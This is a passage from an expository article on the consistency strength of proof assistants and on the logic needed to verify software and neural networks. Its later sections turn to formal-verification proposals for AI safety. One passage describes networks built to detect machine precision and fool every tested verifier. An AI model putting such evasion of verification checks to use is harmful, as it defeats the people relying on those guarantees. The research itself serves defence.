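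| Mizar | Tarski–Grothendieck set theory | Above ZFC∞ | Its axioms |

ACL2, which chip makers use to verify processors, has the weakest logic in the table. To define a recursive function, a user normally has to prove that some ordinal below ε0 gets smaller at every recursive call. This gives ACL2 induction up to ε0, the principle that Gentzen added to PRA, so ACL2 can prove Con(PA). It can also prove that every Goodstein sequence ends, which PA cannot prove. A separate facility for quantifiers adds some strength but leaves the logic far below second-order arithmetic.

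At the other end, Mizar has an axiom that every set belongs to a universe, a set closed under the usual set-forming operations. Each universe belongs to a larger one, so there are infinitely many inaccessible cardinals, which is more than ZFC∞ can prove. Metamath's library includes an equivalent axiom as an option, and each theorem's page lists the axioms its proof uses.

### A model of HOL

HOL is weaker than ZFC because ZFC can construct a model of it, a collection of sets in which every HOL theorem is true. Set theorists arrange all sets in levels. V(0) is empty, and V(α+1) contains every subset of V(α), so the first levels have 0, 1, 2, 4, 16 and 65,536 members. A limit level such as V(ω) contains everything in the levels before it. V(ω) includes each natural number, coded as a finite set, and V(ω+1) includes the set ℕ of all natural numbers. The next limit level, V(ω+ω), contains everything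 in V(ω), V(ω+1), V(ω+2) and so on.

HOL starts with a type of truth values and an infinite type of individuals. For any types A and B, it also has a type of functions from A to B. In the model, these types are respectively {0, 1}, ℕ, and the set of all functions from A to B. If A and B are in V(ω+n), then their members are too. Ordered pairs of members are in V(ω+n+2), a function is a set of such pairs and so is in V(ω+n+3), and the function type is a set of functions and so is in V(ω+n+4). Since a type expression contains only finitely many function arrows, its set always appears below level ω+ω.

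Users can also define a new type as a nonempty subset of an existing one, which doesn't raise the level. Some HOL theorems contain type variables and hold for every type, so in the model they must hold for every nonempty set in V(ω+ω).

HOL's axioms are true in this model. The axiom of infinity requires a function on the individuals that never takes the same value twice and misses at least one value. Adding 1 is such a function on ℕ. HOL also has an operator that picks an object with a given property if one exists. The model interprets this operator using a function that selects one member of each nonempty set in V(ω+ω). Such a function exists by the axiom of choice. The rules of inference preserve truth, so every theorem is true in the model. A contradiction would be false there, so HOL is consistent.

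ZFC can carry out this argument, so it proves Con(HOL). It needs the axiom of replacement to show that V(ω+ω) exists. Under this axiom, if a rule assigns a set to each member of a given set, the assigned sets together form a set. V(ω+ω) satisfies every other axiom of ZFC but not replacement, because it contains V(ω+n) for each natural number n but doesn't contain the set of all these V(ω+n). In 1949, John Kemeny found a different argument that proves HOL consistent in set theory without replacement.

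Isabelle/HOL lets users define the same constant differently at different types, but it has the same basic axioms. Bresolin and Mamino mention a program by Krauss and Schropp that automatically translates Isabelle/HOL proofs into set theory.

The model works for HOL because no HOL type can depend on a number, but Lean allows such types. A user can define T(0) as the natural numbers and T(n+1) as the type of all sets of members of T(n), then form the type of all pairs (n, x) with x in T(n). This type is larger than any set in V(ω+ω), so a model of Lean needs much larger sets.

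### Set theory inside type theory

CIC has an infinite series of universes, Type 1, Type 2 and so on, each a member of the next. It also has a type called Prop, whose members are propositions. Prop is impredicative, which means a proposition can quantify over any type, including Prop itself, and still be a member of Prop.

Werner represents sets as trees, adapting an idea of Peter Aczel's. A tree consists of an index type A, taken from some universe, and a tree assigned to each member of A. It represents the set of all the assigned trees. For the empty set, the index type has no members. For the set {x, y}, it has two members, "true" and "false", and the tree assigns x to one and y to the other. For the set of natural numbers, it is the type of natural numbers.

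Different trees can represent the same set. For example, assigning the empty set to both "true" and "false" gives {∅, ∅}, which is the same set as {∅}. Werner therefore defines two trees as equal if each branch of either one equals some branch of the other, and says that x is a member of a tree if x equals one of its branches.

The axioms of set theory then become statements about trees. Pairing, union and infinity follow directly from CIC's inductive types, but other axioms need more than those types.

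The power set axiom relies on impredicativity. A subset of a tree with index type A corresponds to a predicate on A, a function from A to Prop. The type of these predicates belongs to the same universe as A, so it can serve as the index type for the power set. Because Prop is impredicative, a predicate can quantify over all trees. In a predicative system such as Agda's, a statement about all trees belongs to a higher universe, so it can't appear in such a predicate. With impredicative Prop and the law of excluded middle, Werner obtains Zermelo set theory, roughly ZFC without replacement and choice.

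Replacement needs a further axiom. Suppose that for every member of A there is exactly one tree with a certain property. Collecting these trees into a set requires a function that returns the right tree for each member of A, but CIC doesn't let a program extract a tree from a proof in Prop that it exists. Werner adds an axiom that turns a proof of "for every a there is a b with property P" into a function that takes each a to such a b. With this axiom, the trees satisfy all of ZF.

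To obtain ZFC, the trees must also satisfy the set-theoretic axiom of choice. A function that picks a member of each set might pick different members for two trees that represent the same set, so Werner adds a second axiom, which supplies a function that chooses one representative from each group of equivalent objects. Lean's single choice axiom extracts a member from any type proved nonempty. Together with Lean's other axioms, it can replace both of Werner's axioms, and it also implies excluded middle. Werner conjectured that his two axioms imply excluded middle too.

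Martin-Löf type theory lacks excluded middle, but programs can extract objects from its proofs of existence. Adding excluded middle for all its types raises its strength from below second-order arithmetic to at least that of ZF, because Aczel's original trees then satisfy all the axioms of ZF. An Agda user can make this change with one line of code.

Extra universes provide inaccessible cardinals. Werner builds a second type of trees one universe lower, whose members represent "small" sets. This type can serve as an index type in the higher universe, so a single tree there can have all the small sets as its branches. That tree represents a set closed under the usual set-forming operations, as a universe in set theory must be. Repeating this gives ZFC with n inaccessible cardinals inside CIC with n + 2 universes, assuming excluded middle and the added axioms. In 1997, Werner had not yet written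 the formal proof that the set of small sets yields an inaccessible cardinal, but said it was reasonable to expect this result.

Inductive types and choice seem to account for much of this strength. In his thread, Olšák asks whether ordinary ZFC could model a version of Lean without choice or any inductive types except perhaps the natural numbers. Carneiro thinks it probably could, because without recursion on such types one can bound their sizes much as in HOL. Olšák later suggests that the sets below ω·ω might be enough, but nobody in the thread gives a proof.

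### What remains open for Rocq

Rocq doesn't assume excluded middle or Werner's choice axioms by default, but users can add them. Kirst and Smolka show that excluded middle and an operator that picks out a uniquely described tree are enough to build, for every n, a model of set theory with exactly n universes. With these additions, Rocq is at least as strong as ZFC∞.

Without the additions, we only have bounds on the strength of CIC. Werner left open how much choice CIC needs to match ZF or ZFC, and whether CIC can be modeled without inaccessible cardinals. Werner's model interprets the universes of CIC as sets below inaccessible cardinals, and needs i − 1 of these cardinals for i universes. This gives only an upper bound, so the true strength of plain CIC could be much lower.

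The upper bounds also don't fully apply to the system people run. A discussion on the Rocq forum, *Does proof of coq consistency need axiom of choice?*, compares two set-theoretic models, Lee and Werner's from 2011 and Timany and Sozeau's. Neither fully covers how Rocq checks that recursive functions terminate. Rocq simplifies the body of a function before looking for recursive calls, and Lee and Werner don't discuss this step. Timany and Sozeau avoid it by assuming that programs use only a standard set of recursion operators, so a user's program must first be translated to use those operators.

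Timany and Sozeau also think that Lee and Werner's approach assumes that simplification always ends, which would already imply that the system is sound. One forum commenter disputes the importance of this, since a simplification that never ends would probably make the checker run forever rather than accept a false theorem. That seems right, but it doesn't supply the missing part of either proof.

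### Lean inside set theory

Lean adds three axioms to its version of CIC. One makes equivalent propositions equal, another allows quotients (which identify equivalent objects), and the third is the axiom of choice. Lean's kernel itself implements the theory without these axioms. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2025) notes that this smaller theory is less well studied and that the soundness proof is for the theory with the axioms.

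Carneiro's model follows the same general plan as Werner's:

- A true proposition becomes a set with one member, and a false proposition becomes the empty set. Prop is the set of these two possibilities.
- A function type becomes the set of all functions of that type.
- The higher universes, after the first, become levels V(κ) of the set hierarchy, where each κ is an inaccessible cardinal.

Each proposition corresponds to a set, and a proof of the proposition becomes a member of that set. A Lean proof of a false proposition would be a member of the empty set, which has no members, so Lean is consistent.

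In this model, impredicativity doesn't require larger sets. The statement "P(x) holds for every x" becomes the one-member set or the empty set, however large the type of x is. The universes do require larger sets, because a universe that contains a type A, and a type B(a) for each a in A, must also contain the type of functions that take each a to a member of B(a). A level V(κ) has this property if κ is inaccessible, since any set smaller than κ has a power set smaller than κ, and any union of fewer than κ sets, each smaller than κ, is also smaller than κ.

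Each Lean proof uses finitely many universes, so finitely many inaccessible cardinals are enough to interpret it. ZFC∞ provides any finite number of these cardinals, so Lean is consistent if ZFC∞ is. Conversely, for each particular n, Lean can construct a model of ZFC with n inaccessible cardinals, which is why the abstract that Broekhoff reproduces calls the bound optimal.

These results are about Lean's ideal rules, but its checker rejects some proofs that those rules allow. This is because Lean treats two types as interchangeable if its computation rules make them equal, and Carneiro showed that no algorithm can always decide whether they do. Broekhoff gives an example with a function that keeps unfolding for as long as a Turing machine runs, so comparing two expressions amounts to deciding whether the machine halts. This limitation can't make the checker accept a contradiction.

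### The same theorems about numbers

Bresolin and Mamino prove that Lean and ZFC∞ have the same theorems in the language of second-order arithmetic. The two systems therefore agree about Π2 statements such as the twin prime conjecture, which equiconsistency alone doesn't show.

Comparing the two systems requires translating each sentence into both. In set theory, the numbers become the usual finite sets, starting with ∅ for 0, and sets of numbers become subsets of ℕ. In Lean, the numbers become members of Nat, its ordinary type of natural numbers, and sets of numbers become sets of members of Nat. Bresolin and Mamino insist on these translations because they are what users of the two systems have in mind.

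Other translations could give wrong answers. Lean proves Con(ZFC), so it can also construct a model of ZFC + ¬Con(ZFC). One of that model's "natural numbers" appears to encode a contradiction in ZFC, but no such number exists in Lean's ordinary Nat. A translation therefore needs a model of set theory whose natural numbers match Nat.

The proof has one chain of implications for each direction, where φ is any sentence of second-order arithmetic:

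1. If ZFC with n inaccessible cardinals proves φ, then Lean proves that φ is true in Werner's model, and therefore Lean proves φ.
2. If Lean proves φ, then ZFC∞ proves that φ is true in Carneiro's model of Lean, and therefore ZFC∞ proves φ.

In the first chain, a proof of φ in ZFC∞ uses finitely many axioms, so it needs only n inaccessible cardinals, for some finite n. Lean can build Werner's tree model of ZFC with n inaccessibles. The axioms used in the proof all hold in this model, so φ does too.

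The last step moves from the numbers in the model to Nat. Bresolin and Mamino define two one-to-one correspondences. The first matches each member of Nat with the corresponding tree and preserves addition and multiplication. The second matches sets of members of Nat with subsets of the model's ℕ. They then show, working up from the simplest formulas, that a formula is true in the model exactly when it is true in Lean. For example, a statement that begins "for every n" has the same truth value in both because n ranges over matching numbers. Their formal proof of this step is in Lean 4.

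The second chain needs an extra step because Carneiro's model directly covers only a restricted form of Lean, in which most inductive types are trees of a standard kind. Bresolin and Mamino first replace Nat with an equivalent type of this kind. In Carneiro's model, this type becomes a countable set that matches ℕ in set theory, with the same addition and multiplication. A Lean proof of φ becomes a member of the set for φ, so that set isn't empty. Another argument on the structure of formulas shows that the set is nonempty only if φ is true in set theory.

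A mathematician who accepts ZFC∞ can therefore accept a Lean proof of the twin prime conjecture, because ZFC∞ proves the same statement. The result also covers much of analysis, but second-order arithmetic can't quantify over all functions from real numbers to real numbers. Rute (2025) asked a similar question in the Lean forum thread *Do Lean and Set theory prove the same arithmetic facts?*, and James Hanson replied with an informal argument that the agreement extends to any structure that ZFC can define uniquely up to isomorphism, except for statements that mention Lean's choice function itself.

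The theorem depends on reading ZFC∞ as ZFC plus, for each number n, the axiom that there are at least n strongly inaccessible cardinals. Bresolin and Mamino describe it as ZFC plus "there are infinitely many strongly inaccessible cardinals", but their proof uses only finitely many each time. That single axiom would be too strong, because it proves that ZFC∞ is consistent. If there are infinitely many inaccessible cardinals, then for every n, the sets of rank below the (n+1)th form a model of ZFC with n inaccessible cardinals. Any contradiction in ZFC∞ would use finitely many axioms, so it would hold in one of these models, which is impossible.

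So ZFC with the single axiom proves Con(ZFC∞). By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, ZFC∞ can't prove Con(ZFC∞) if ZFC∞ is consistent. Lean can't prove it either, because Con(ZFC∞) is a statement about numbers and Lean has the same theorems about numbers as ZFC∞. Lean can prove that ZFC with 5 inaccessible cardinals is consistent, or with 500, but it can't prove the single statement that ZFC with n inaccessible cardinals is consistent for every n.

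### An error in the proof of unique typing

Carneiro claimed to prove in his 2019 thesis that Lean has unique typing, meaning that if an expression has two types, Lean's rules make those types equal. In the full *Lean4Lean* paper, he reports an error in a technical lemma in the proof and now treats unique typing as a conjecture.

The proof is difficult because Lean's typing rules refer to equality between expressions, while its equality rules refer to types. Carneiro tried to break this circle in his thesis by assigning numbered levels to derivations. His proof required that substituting an expression of level j into one of level i give a result no higher than the larger of i and j, but the only guaranteed limit is i + j. With levels 2 and 3, the result might have level 5 when the proof allows at most 3, so the induction fails. Carneiro still believes the conjecture and suggests several ways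 to repair the proof.

Carneiro also holds that soundness is unaffected, because the thesis contains other constructions of the set-theoretic model that don't use unique typing. This is plausible, since a model only has to assign each expression a suitable set, which doesn't require the rules to make all of the expression's types equal. However, according to the thesis abstract, Carneiro built the model using unique typing, so the consistency result now depends on one of the alternatives. In January 2025, Broekhoff listed a machine-checked consistency proof for Lean's type theory as a remaining step.

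Lean 4 also has features that the 2019 soundness proof doesn't cover. Carneiro names two that significantly affect the theory: a more flexible form of inductive type, and a rule that makes a structure equal to the one rebuilt from its components. A later dissertation by Sebastian Ullrich covers some of the changes. Bresolin and Mamino's second chain, which justifies trusting a Lean proof, relies on Carneiro's 2019 description of Lean, so it doesn't automatically extend to every feature of Lean 4. Their first chain doesn't use that description.

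## How much strength do proofs about software and neural networks need?

Lean can prove far more about numbers than a typical correctness claim requires. How strong a logic a claim needs depends mainly on its form. Claims about what a program returns can usually be proved in a weak logic, while claims that it halts can require a much stronger one. Bounds on a neural network's output often need little more than arithmetic with fractions.

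### Invariants and functional correctness

In 1969, Tony Hoare introduced a method that became the standard way to prove what a program does. A Hoare triple {P} C {Q} states that if condition P holds before program C runs, and C finishes, then condition Q holds afterwards. Each construct of the programming language has its own rule for proving triples. The rule for loops requires an invariant, a condition that each pass through the loop preserves. If the invariant holds before the loop starts, then when the loop ends, the invariant still holds and the loop's test is false.

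For the square-root program, the invariant is r² ≤ n. Hoare's rules reduce the correctness claim to three statements that no longer mention a program:

1. 0² ≤ n.
2. If r² ≤ n and (r+1)² ≤ n, then (r+1)² ≤ n.
3. If r² ≤ n and (r+1)² > n, then r² ≤ n < (r+1)².

The conditions are that the loop invariant holds at the start, that each pass preserves it, and that it implies the answer is right at the end. All three follow from logic and the simplest laws of arithmetic.

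Stephen Cook proved in 1978 that this reduction works for every true triple about programs built from assignments, conditionals and loops. Hoare's rules can derive any such triple if the proof may use any true statement of arithmetic as a premise. The main step is to show that the language of arithmetic can always express a suitable invariant. This is possible because a single number can encode a whole run of a program. Logicians call this result relative completeness, since no formal system proves every true statement of arithmetic. If a system with Hoare's rules fails to prove a true triple, it is always because it cannot prove some true statement of arithmetic.

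The triple {true} C {false} means that C never finishes, because no final state satisfies "false". Let C be the program that searches for a contradiction in ZFC. One loop invariant that works is "no text is a ZFC proof of 0 = 1", since running the loop can't change whether this is true. But proving that the invariant holds at the start means proving Con(ZFC).

Cook's theorem doesn't extend to every programming language. Edmund Clarke showed in 1979 that no comparable set of rules exists for languages that combine certain features, including recursion, nested procedures, global variables and procedures that take other procedures as arguments.

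*Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (Avigad, Ganor and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean to verify part of a system that certifies computations on a blockchain. The company StarkWare encodes a program's run as tables of numbers that must satisfy certain polynomial equations. The paper proves that if the tables satisfy the equations, then the program has a run from the stated start to the stated end. The proof assumes that a randomly chosen value avoids a small set of values that could make false tables pass.

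The tables, the memory and the run all have finite sizes fixed in advance, so a computer could in principle test any instance. The theorem is therefore a Π1 statement, and nothing in it refers to large infinite sets. Much of the work went into modelling the code that generates the equations. Avigad and colleagues left out the code that collects messages from the different components, and made its correctness a hypothesis of the theorem.

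### Termination

To prove that a loop ends, one looks for a quantity that falls at every pass and cannot fall forever. In the square-root program, n − r is such a quantity, because it is a natural number and falls by 1 each time r rises by 1. PRA is strong enough for this proof.

Ackermann's function needs more. It has three defining equations:

```
A(0, n)     = n + 1
A(m+1, 0)   = A(m, 1)
A(m+1, n+1) = A(m, A(m+1, n))
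```

Every recursive call either lowers the first argument or keeps it and lowers the second. To prove that the program always halts, suppose that A(m, n) halts for every n. Then A(m+1, 0) halts, and if A(m+1, n) halts, so does A(m+1, n+1). By induction on n, A(m+1, n) halts for every n. Induction on m then shows that A(m, n) halts for every m and n. The induction on m uses the statement "for every n, A(m, n) halts". PA allows induction on this statement, but PRA does not, because it allows induction only on quantifier-free statements.

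PRA can't prove that a program computing Ackermann's function halts on every input, however clever the argument, because the function grows too fast. If a system proves that a program always halts, it can also prove that the program's running time is a total function, because a modified program can count the steps and return the count. PRA can prove only primitive recursive functions total, and A(n, n) eventually outgrows all of them; A(4, 2) already has 19,729 digits. Similarly, the lengths of Goodstein sequences eventually outgrow every function that PA can prove total. But even a fast program can be hard to prove terminating. Consider a program that loops forever if its input is a ZFC proof of 0 = 1 and halts otherwise. If ZFC is consistent, this program halts quickly on every input, but ZFC can't prove that it always halts.

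System F is a small programming language that Jean-Yves Girard introduced in 1972 and John Reynolds found independently in 1974. Its functions can take types as arguments, so a single identity function works for every type. It has no loops or general recursion, and Girard proved that every program in it finishes, a property called normalisation. He also proved that its programs compute exactly the functions on natural numbers that can be proved total in second-order arithmetic.

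Second-order arithmetic therefore cannot prove normalisation for all of System F. If it could, it would prove that the diagonal function D, which adds 1 to the output of the nth System F program on input n, is total. Girard's result would then imply that some System F program computes D, but none can, because D differs from the nth program's output on input n.

Second-order arithmetic proves that each particular System F program finishes. Girard's proof assigns to every type a set of well-behaved programs, and one program involves only finitely many types, so second-order arithmetic can express the definitions needed. A single definition covering all types needs sets of sets of numbers. HOL has these, so it proves normalisation for the whole language.

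| Program | Cannot prove that it always halts | Can prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Square root | | PRA |
| Ackermann's function | PRA | PA |
| Goodstein sequence | PA | ACL2's logic; second-order arithmetic |
| Interpreter for System F | Second-order arithmetic | HOL |

Few engineers need to verify programs that can run as long as the last three. The main exception is the type checker of a proof assistant, which has to evaluate programs in a language at least as expressive as System F.

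### Why a ReLU network poses a finite question

A neural network passes a list of numbers through layers of units called neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the values it receives and applies an activation function to the result. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). A typical robustness claim is that small changes to an input, such as slightly brighter or darker pixels in an image, never change the network's answer. More generally, users want to know that every input in some box leads to an acceptable output.

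The question reduces to finitely many cases, even though the box contains infinitely many points. Each ReLU is either active, with z ≥ 0 and output z, or inactive, with z ≤ 0 and output 0. Once each ReLU is fixed as active or inactive, the output is a linear formula in the inputs, and a counterexample is a solution to a system of linear inequalities. A network with k ReLUs gives at most 2^k such systems.

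A 1902 lemma of Julius Farkas shows that a system of linear inequalities has no solution exactly when some combination of them, with nonnegative multipliers, adds up to a contradiction such as 0 > 0. The multipliers are therefore a certificate that the system has no solution. A checker only has to multiply and add to verify the certificate, even if a solver needed a long search to find it.

For example, on the interval from 0 to 1, the output of the network f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1/2) rises from 0 to 1/2 and then stays level, so f(x) ≤ 1/2 throughout. A counterexample would be an x with f(x) − 1/2 > 0. The table shows what this inequality becomes in each case and what to add to it to get a contradiction. All the multipliers are 1.

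| ReLU(x) | ReLU(x − 1/2) | f(x) − 1/2 > 0 becomes | Add | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Active | 0 > 0 | Nothing | 0 > 0 |
| Active | Inactive | x − 1/2 > 0 | 1/2 − x ≥ 0 | 0 > 0 |
| Inactive | Inactive | −1/2 > 0 | Nothing | −1/2 > 0 |
| Inactive | Active | −x > 0 | x − 1/2 ≥ 0 | −1/2 > 0 |

In the second row, 1/2 − x ≥ 0 holds because the second ReLU is inactive, and in the last row, x − 1/2 ≥ 0 holds because that ReLU is active. The four rows cover every combination of phases, so no counterexample exists.

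A checker relies only on the easy half of Farkas's lemma. Any solution to the inequalities would also satisfy their sum, so if the sum is impossible, there is no solution. PRA can prove this and carry out the arithmetic for any network whose weights are fractions. Whether x ranges over fractions or real numbers makes no difference, because a system of linear inequalities with fractional coefficients has a real solution only if it has a fractional one.

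The number of cases makes verification difficult. The verification problem for ReLU networks is NP-complete, and known methods take exponential time in the worst case. Verifiers therefore avoid splitting into cases where they can. Here x is never negative, so a verifier can treat the first ReLU as active throughout and doesn't need the last two rows.

### Verifiers that produce proofs

Anyone can check a verifier's counterexample by running the network on it. A report that no counterexample exists is harder to check, and verifiers are large programs that repeatedly manipulate rounded numbers, so they can make mistakes. In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) made the verifier Marabou produce certificates for such reports, which to their knowledge no neural network verifier had done before.

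Marabou's certificate is a tree. Each branching point splits a ReLU into its two phases, and each leaf contains evidence of a contradiction, usually a list of multipliers. The tree can also contain lemmas that narrow the range of a variable, each with its own multipliers. In a small example with two ReLUs, the tree has three leaves rather than four, because one phase of the first ReLU leads to a contradiction before the second needs splitting.

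Isac and colleagues tested the method on ACAS Xu, a set of networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. Producing the proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average, and checking them was usually considerably faster than the original verification. The checker fully confirmed 97 of 113 proofs.

That checker also had weaknesses. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that it was written in C++ and used floating-point arithmetic, so it too could make rounding errors. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024), Desmartin, Isac and colleagues wrote a replacement in Imandra, a programming language and prover with exact arithmetic. They proved in Imandra that if the multipliers produce an absurd sum, the network's linear constraints have no solution.

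This proof covers the leaves of the tree. The checker must also confirm that the case splits cover every possibility and that the lemmas are valid. Desmartin and colleagues proved several properties of these parts but left full certification to future work. Their tests showed a trade-off between reliability and the size of proof that the checker can handle.

Each certificate is easy to check. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that the checking time grows only linearly with the number of nonzero coefficients and the length of the fractions. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) extends the approach to other solvers, which can use rounded arithmetic internally as long as they export exact fractions. But the number of certificates in a tree depends on how many splits the verifier makes, and *Abstraction-Based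 Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the number of splits can be exponential in the number of neurons.

Most research on verifiers still concerns what they can solve. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that eight teams competed on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. Proof assistants also need a way to import the certificates. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) describes Vehicle, a tool that lets a proof about a whole physical system use a verified property of the neural network inside it. According to the paper, Vehicle should also be able to import proofs from neural network verifiers, but this feature did not yet exist.

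### Exponentials and rounding

Many networks use activation functions such as the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which linear inequalities can't describe exactly. Alfred Tarski found an algorithm that decides every statement about real numbers that uses only addition, multiplication, comparison and quantifiers. He left open whether such an algorithm exists when statements can also use the exponential function. Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie showed in 1996 that one exists if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved claim in number theory, is true. In 2023, Isac and three colleagues proved that deciding verification questions for networks with a particular set of smooth activation functions is equivalent to Tarski's open problem.

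This matters only when a network's output exactly reaches the limit in the claim. If the output stays strictly below 1 for every input in a box that includes its edges, there is a gap between the largest output and 1. A program can divide the box into smaller and smaller pieces, and compute upper bounds for the exponentials to more and more digits, until the bounds are tight enough to fit within the gap. This finite calculation is a proof that a weak system can check. If the largest output is exactly 1, the calculation may go on forever without settling whether the output ever exceeds 1.

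Computers don't use real numbers, however. The usual 32-bit floating-point format has 1,065,353,217 numbers from 0 to 1, so one could verify a claim about f by running the program on all of them. This is infeasible for a network with hundreds of inputs, but there are only finitely many cases, so logical strength is still not the obstacle.

Rounding can nevertheless make a proved claim false. If 0.1 replaces 1/2 in the example, so that f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.1), the same four certificates prove that f(x) ≤ 0.1 over the real numbers. A 32-bit machine stores 0.1 as about 0.1000000015. On input 1, it subtracts this from 1 and rounds the result to about 0.8999999762. It then subtracts that number from 1 and returns about 0.1000000238, which is greater than its stored value of 0.1. The claim still holds with 1/2. When x is at least 1/2, both subtractions are exact and the program returns 1/2.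 When x is smaller, the second ReLU returns 0 even if the machine rounds x − 1/2, so the program returns x.

*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives another example, the SoftSign activation function, which never decreases over the real numbers but sometimes does in 32-bit arithmetic. An attacker can exploit such differences. In *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity built networks that detect the order and precision of a machine's calculations and change their behavior accordingly. These networks fooled every verifier the researchers tested. Adding the same floating-point numbers in a different order can give a different sum, so even a claim about 32-bit arithmetic has to specify how the machine adds.

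*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) aims to reduce the gap by defining networks inside Lean. A single definition can be interpreted with exact numbers, 32-bit numbers or intervals, and Lean checks external certificates against it. This also helps with ordinary mistakes, such as exporting a network with the wrong image padding, which would cause a verifier to certify a different network from the one in use. The proof does not cover the fast code that runs on graphics processors, which the paper explicitly assumes to be correct.

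### Programs that ZFC cannot settle

Proofs about some programs require more than ZFC, even when the programs are very small. Let BB(n) be the largest number of steps that a Turing machine with n states and two symbols can take before halting, if it starts on a blank tape. Researchers proved in Rocq that BB(5) is 47,176,870, but for large enough n, ZFC cannot prove the value of BB(n).

Suppose an n-state machine halts if and only if ZFC is inconsistent, and ZFC proves that BB(n) equals some number b. If ZFC is consistent, the machine won't halt within b steps, and ZFC can prove this because the run is finite. Using the value of BB(n), ZFC can then prove that the machine never halts, and hence Con(ZFC). This contradicts Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

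The 215-state machine is of this kind, so ZFC, if consistent, cannot determine BB(215). According to BusyBeaverWiki, the record fell four times between 11 and 21 October 2026. The discoverers of the 254-state and 230-state machines used ChatGPT, and AI systems helped write the Rocq proofs for the last three machines. *Hardness of busy beaver value BB(15)* (2021) reports Scott Aaronson's conjecture that ZFC cannot determine BB(20) and PA cannot determine BB(10).

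Even Lean cannot prove whether a 493-state machine from February 2026 halts, if the theory that the machine searches for contradictions is consistent. That theory is ZFC plus the axiom that there are arbitrarily large subtle cardinals, which are much larger than the first inaccessible cardinals. The theory proves that ZFC∞ is consistent, so a Lean proof that the machine never halts would give a Lean proof of Con(ZFC∞), which is impossible if ZFC∞ is consistent.

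People designed all these machines to be difficult, but a proof checker is the clearest practical example of the same problem. Saying that a correct checker for ZFC will never accept a proof of 0 = 1 is equivalent to saying that ZFC is consistent.

### A learning problem that depends on the continuum hypothesis

Shai Ben-David and four colleagues found a different kind of independence in *Learnability can be undecidable* (2019). In their example, someone must choose advertisements that suit as many of a website's visitors as possible after seeing only a sample of them. In the mathematical version, each visitor is a real number between 0 and 1, drawn from an unknown probability distribution that involves only finitely many numbers. From a sample, the learner must name a finite set that probably contains most of the probability.

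Ben-David and colleagues proved that the ZFC axioms do not settle whether some learner can do this with a sample size that works for every such distribution. They reduced the question to a form of data compression. If visitors were natural numbers, any two could be compressed to the larger, m, because the finite set {0, 1, …, m} contains both.

The continuum hypothesis makes something similar possible for real numbers. It implies that the numbers between 0 and 1 can be well-ordered so that each has only countably many predecessors. Given three of these numbers, the scheme keeps the one that comes last in this ordering. Its predecessors can be listed as items 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the scheme also keeps whichever of the other two numbers appears later in that list. The two numbers kept are enough to reconstruct a finite set that contains all three. If there are enough infinite sizes between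 the natural numbers and the real numbers, no such scheme exists for any sample size, and learning is impossible.

But the result concerns arbitrary functions, so a learner in this sense need not be a program. Ben-David and colleagues traced the problem to this feature of the definition. K. P. Hart's *Machine learning and the continuum hypothesis* (2019) showed that the compression cannot use a Borel function, which excludes any method that resembles an ordinary calculation on real numbers. Alberto Gandolfi argued in 2020 that an algorithm can determine the necessary sample size, although very slowly, if one knows a limit on how many points the distribution involves.

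On an actual computer the original problem is trivial, because the machine can represent only finitely many numbers between 0 and 1 and the learner can list all of them. Assuming the continuum hypothesis also doesn't change which correctness claims about programs ZFC can prove. The independence result is correct, but it is no reason to use a stronger system to verify learning software.

### Claims about an AI system's effects on the world

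The most ambitious proposals would apply formal proofs to what an AI system does in the world. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues describe an approach with three components. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the model. The certificate may give an upper bound on the probability of harm rather than guarantee that harm is impossible.

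For an AI system that controls a power grid, the model might give the probability of each possible response to a command, and the specification might require the voltage to stay within limits for a day. If the model has finitely many states and its probabilities are fractions, the probability of a violation is a finite sum. Calculating this sum could take far too much computation, but it requires no strong axioms. A claim about every future day is harder, but it is still only a Π1 statement if it puts a computable limit on the risk after n days, for every n.

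Writing the specification is harder for a claim such as "this system will never help anyone to build a weapon". Someone has to define "help" and "weapon" in terms of the system's outputs and their consequences, and no checker can determine whether the definition is right. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes a milder version of this problem. Hickey directed AI agents that wrote verified software and designed a chip in five weeks. Lean checked the mathematical proofs, and no human reviewed them. Hickey spent time on the statements instead. The agents examined each written objective for gaps and inconsistencies, and produced simpler restatements that Lean proved to follow from the full specification. Hickey concludes that only the person who wants something can judge whether a specification matches it.

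Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) mainly criticizes the world model. Dickson argues that proofs apply to symbols, and that nobody can model the most worrying threats accurately enough for a proof to guarantee much about them. For instance, proving that a new DNA sequence is harmless would require a reliable model of its effects on the human body. Even a perfect model would need accurate measurements of the current state of the world. Dickson doubts that advanced AI will soon overcome these limits.

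Supporters reply that a model can be useful without being complete. Its builders can include uncertainty in it and assume the worst where they lack knowledge, and a monitor can switch the system to a safer mode when observations contradict the model. This reply is convincing for a power grid, where engineers already have good models and know which quantities to measure, but less so for a system that talks to millions of people, because assuming the worst about human reactions would rule out almost everything the system might say.

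Tegmark and Steve Omohundro also propose narrower guarantees in *Provably safe systems* (2023), such as hardware that runs only programs with a proof that they obey certain rules. These guarantees concern software and circuits, so they are easier to specify, but complete coverage is still difficult. For example, in the version of the chip that Hickey submitted on 10 August 2026, 288 of the 902 one-bit storage elements came from designs that Lean had checked. The other 614 came from hardware code that AI agents wrote directly.

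## Why use a stronger system than the theorem needs?

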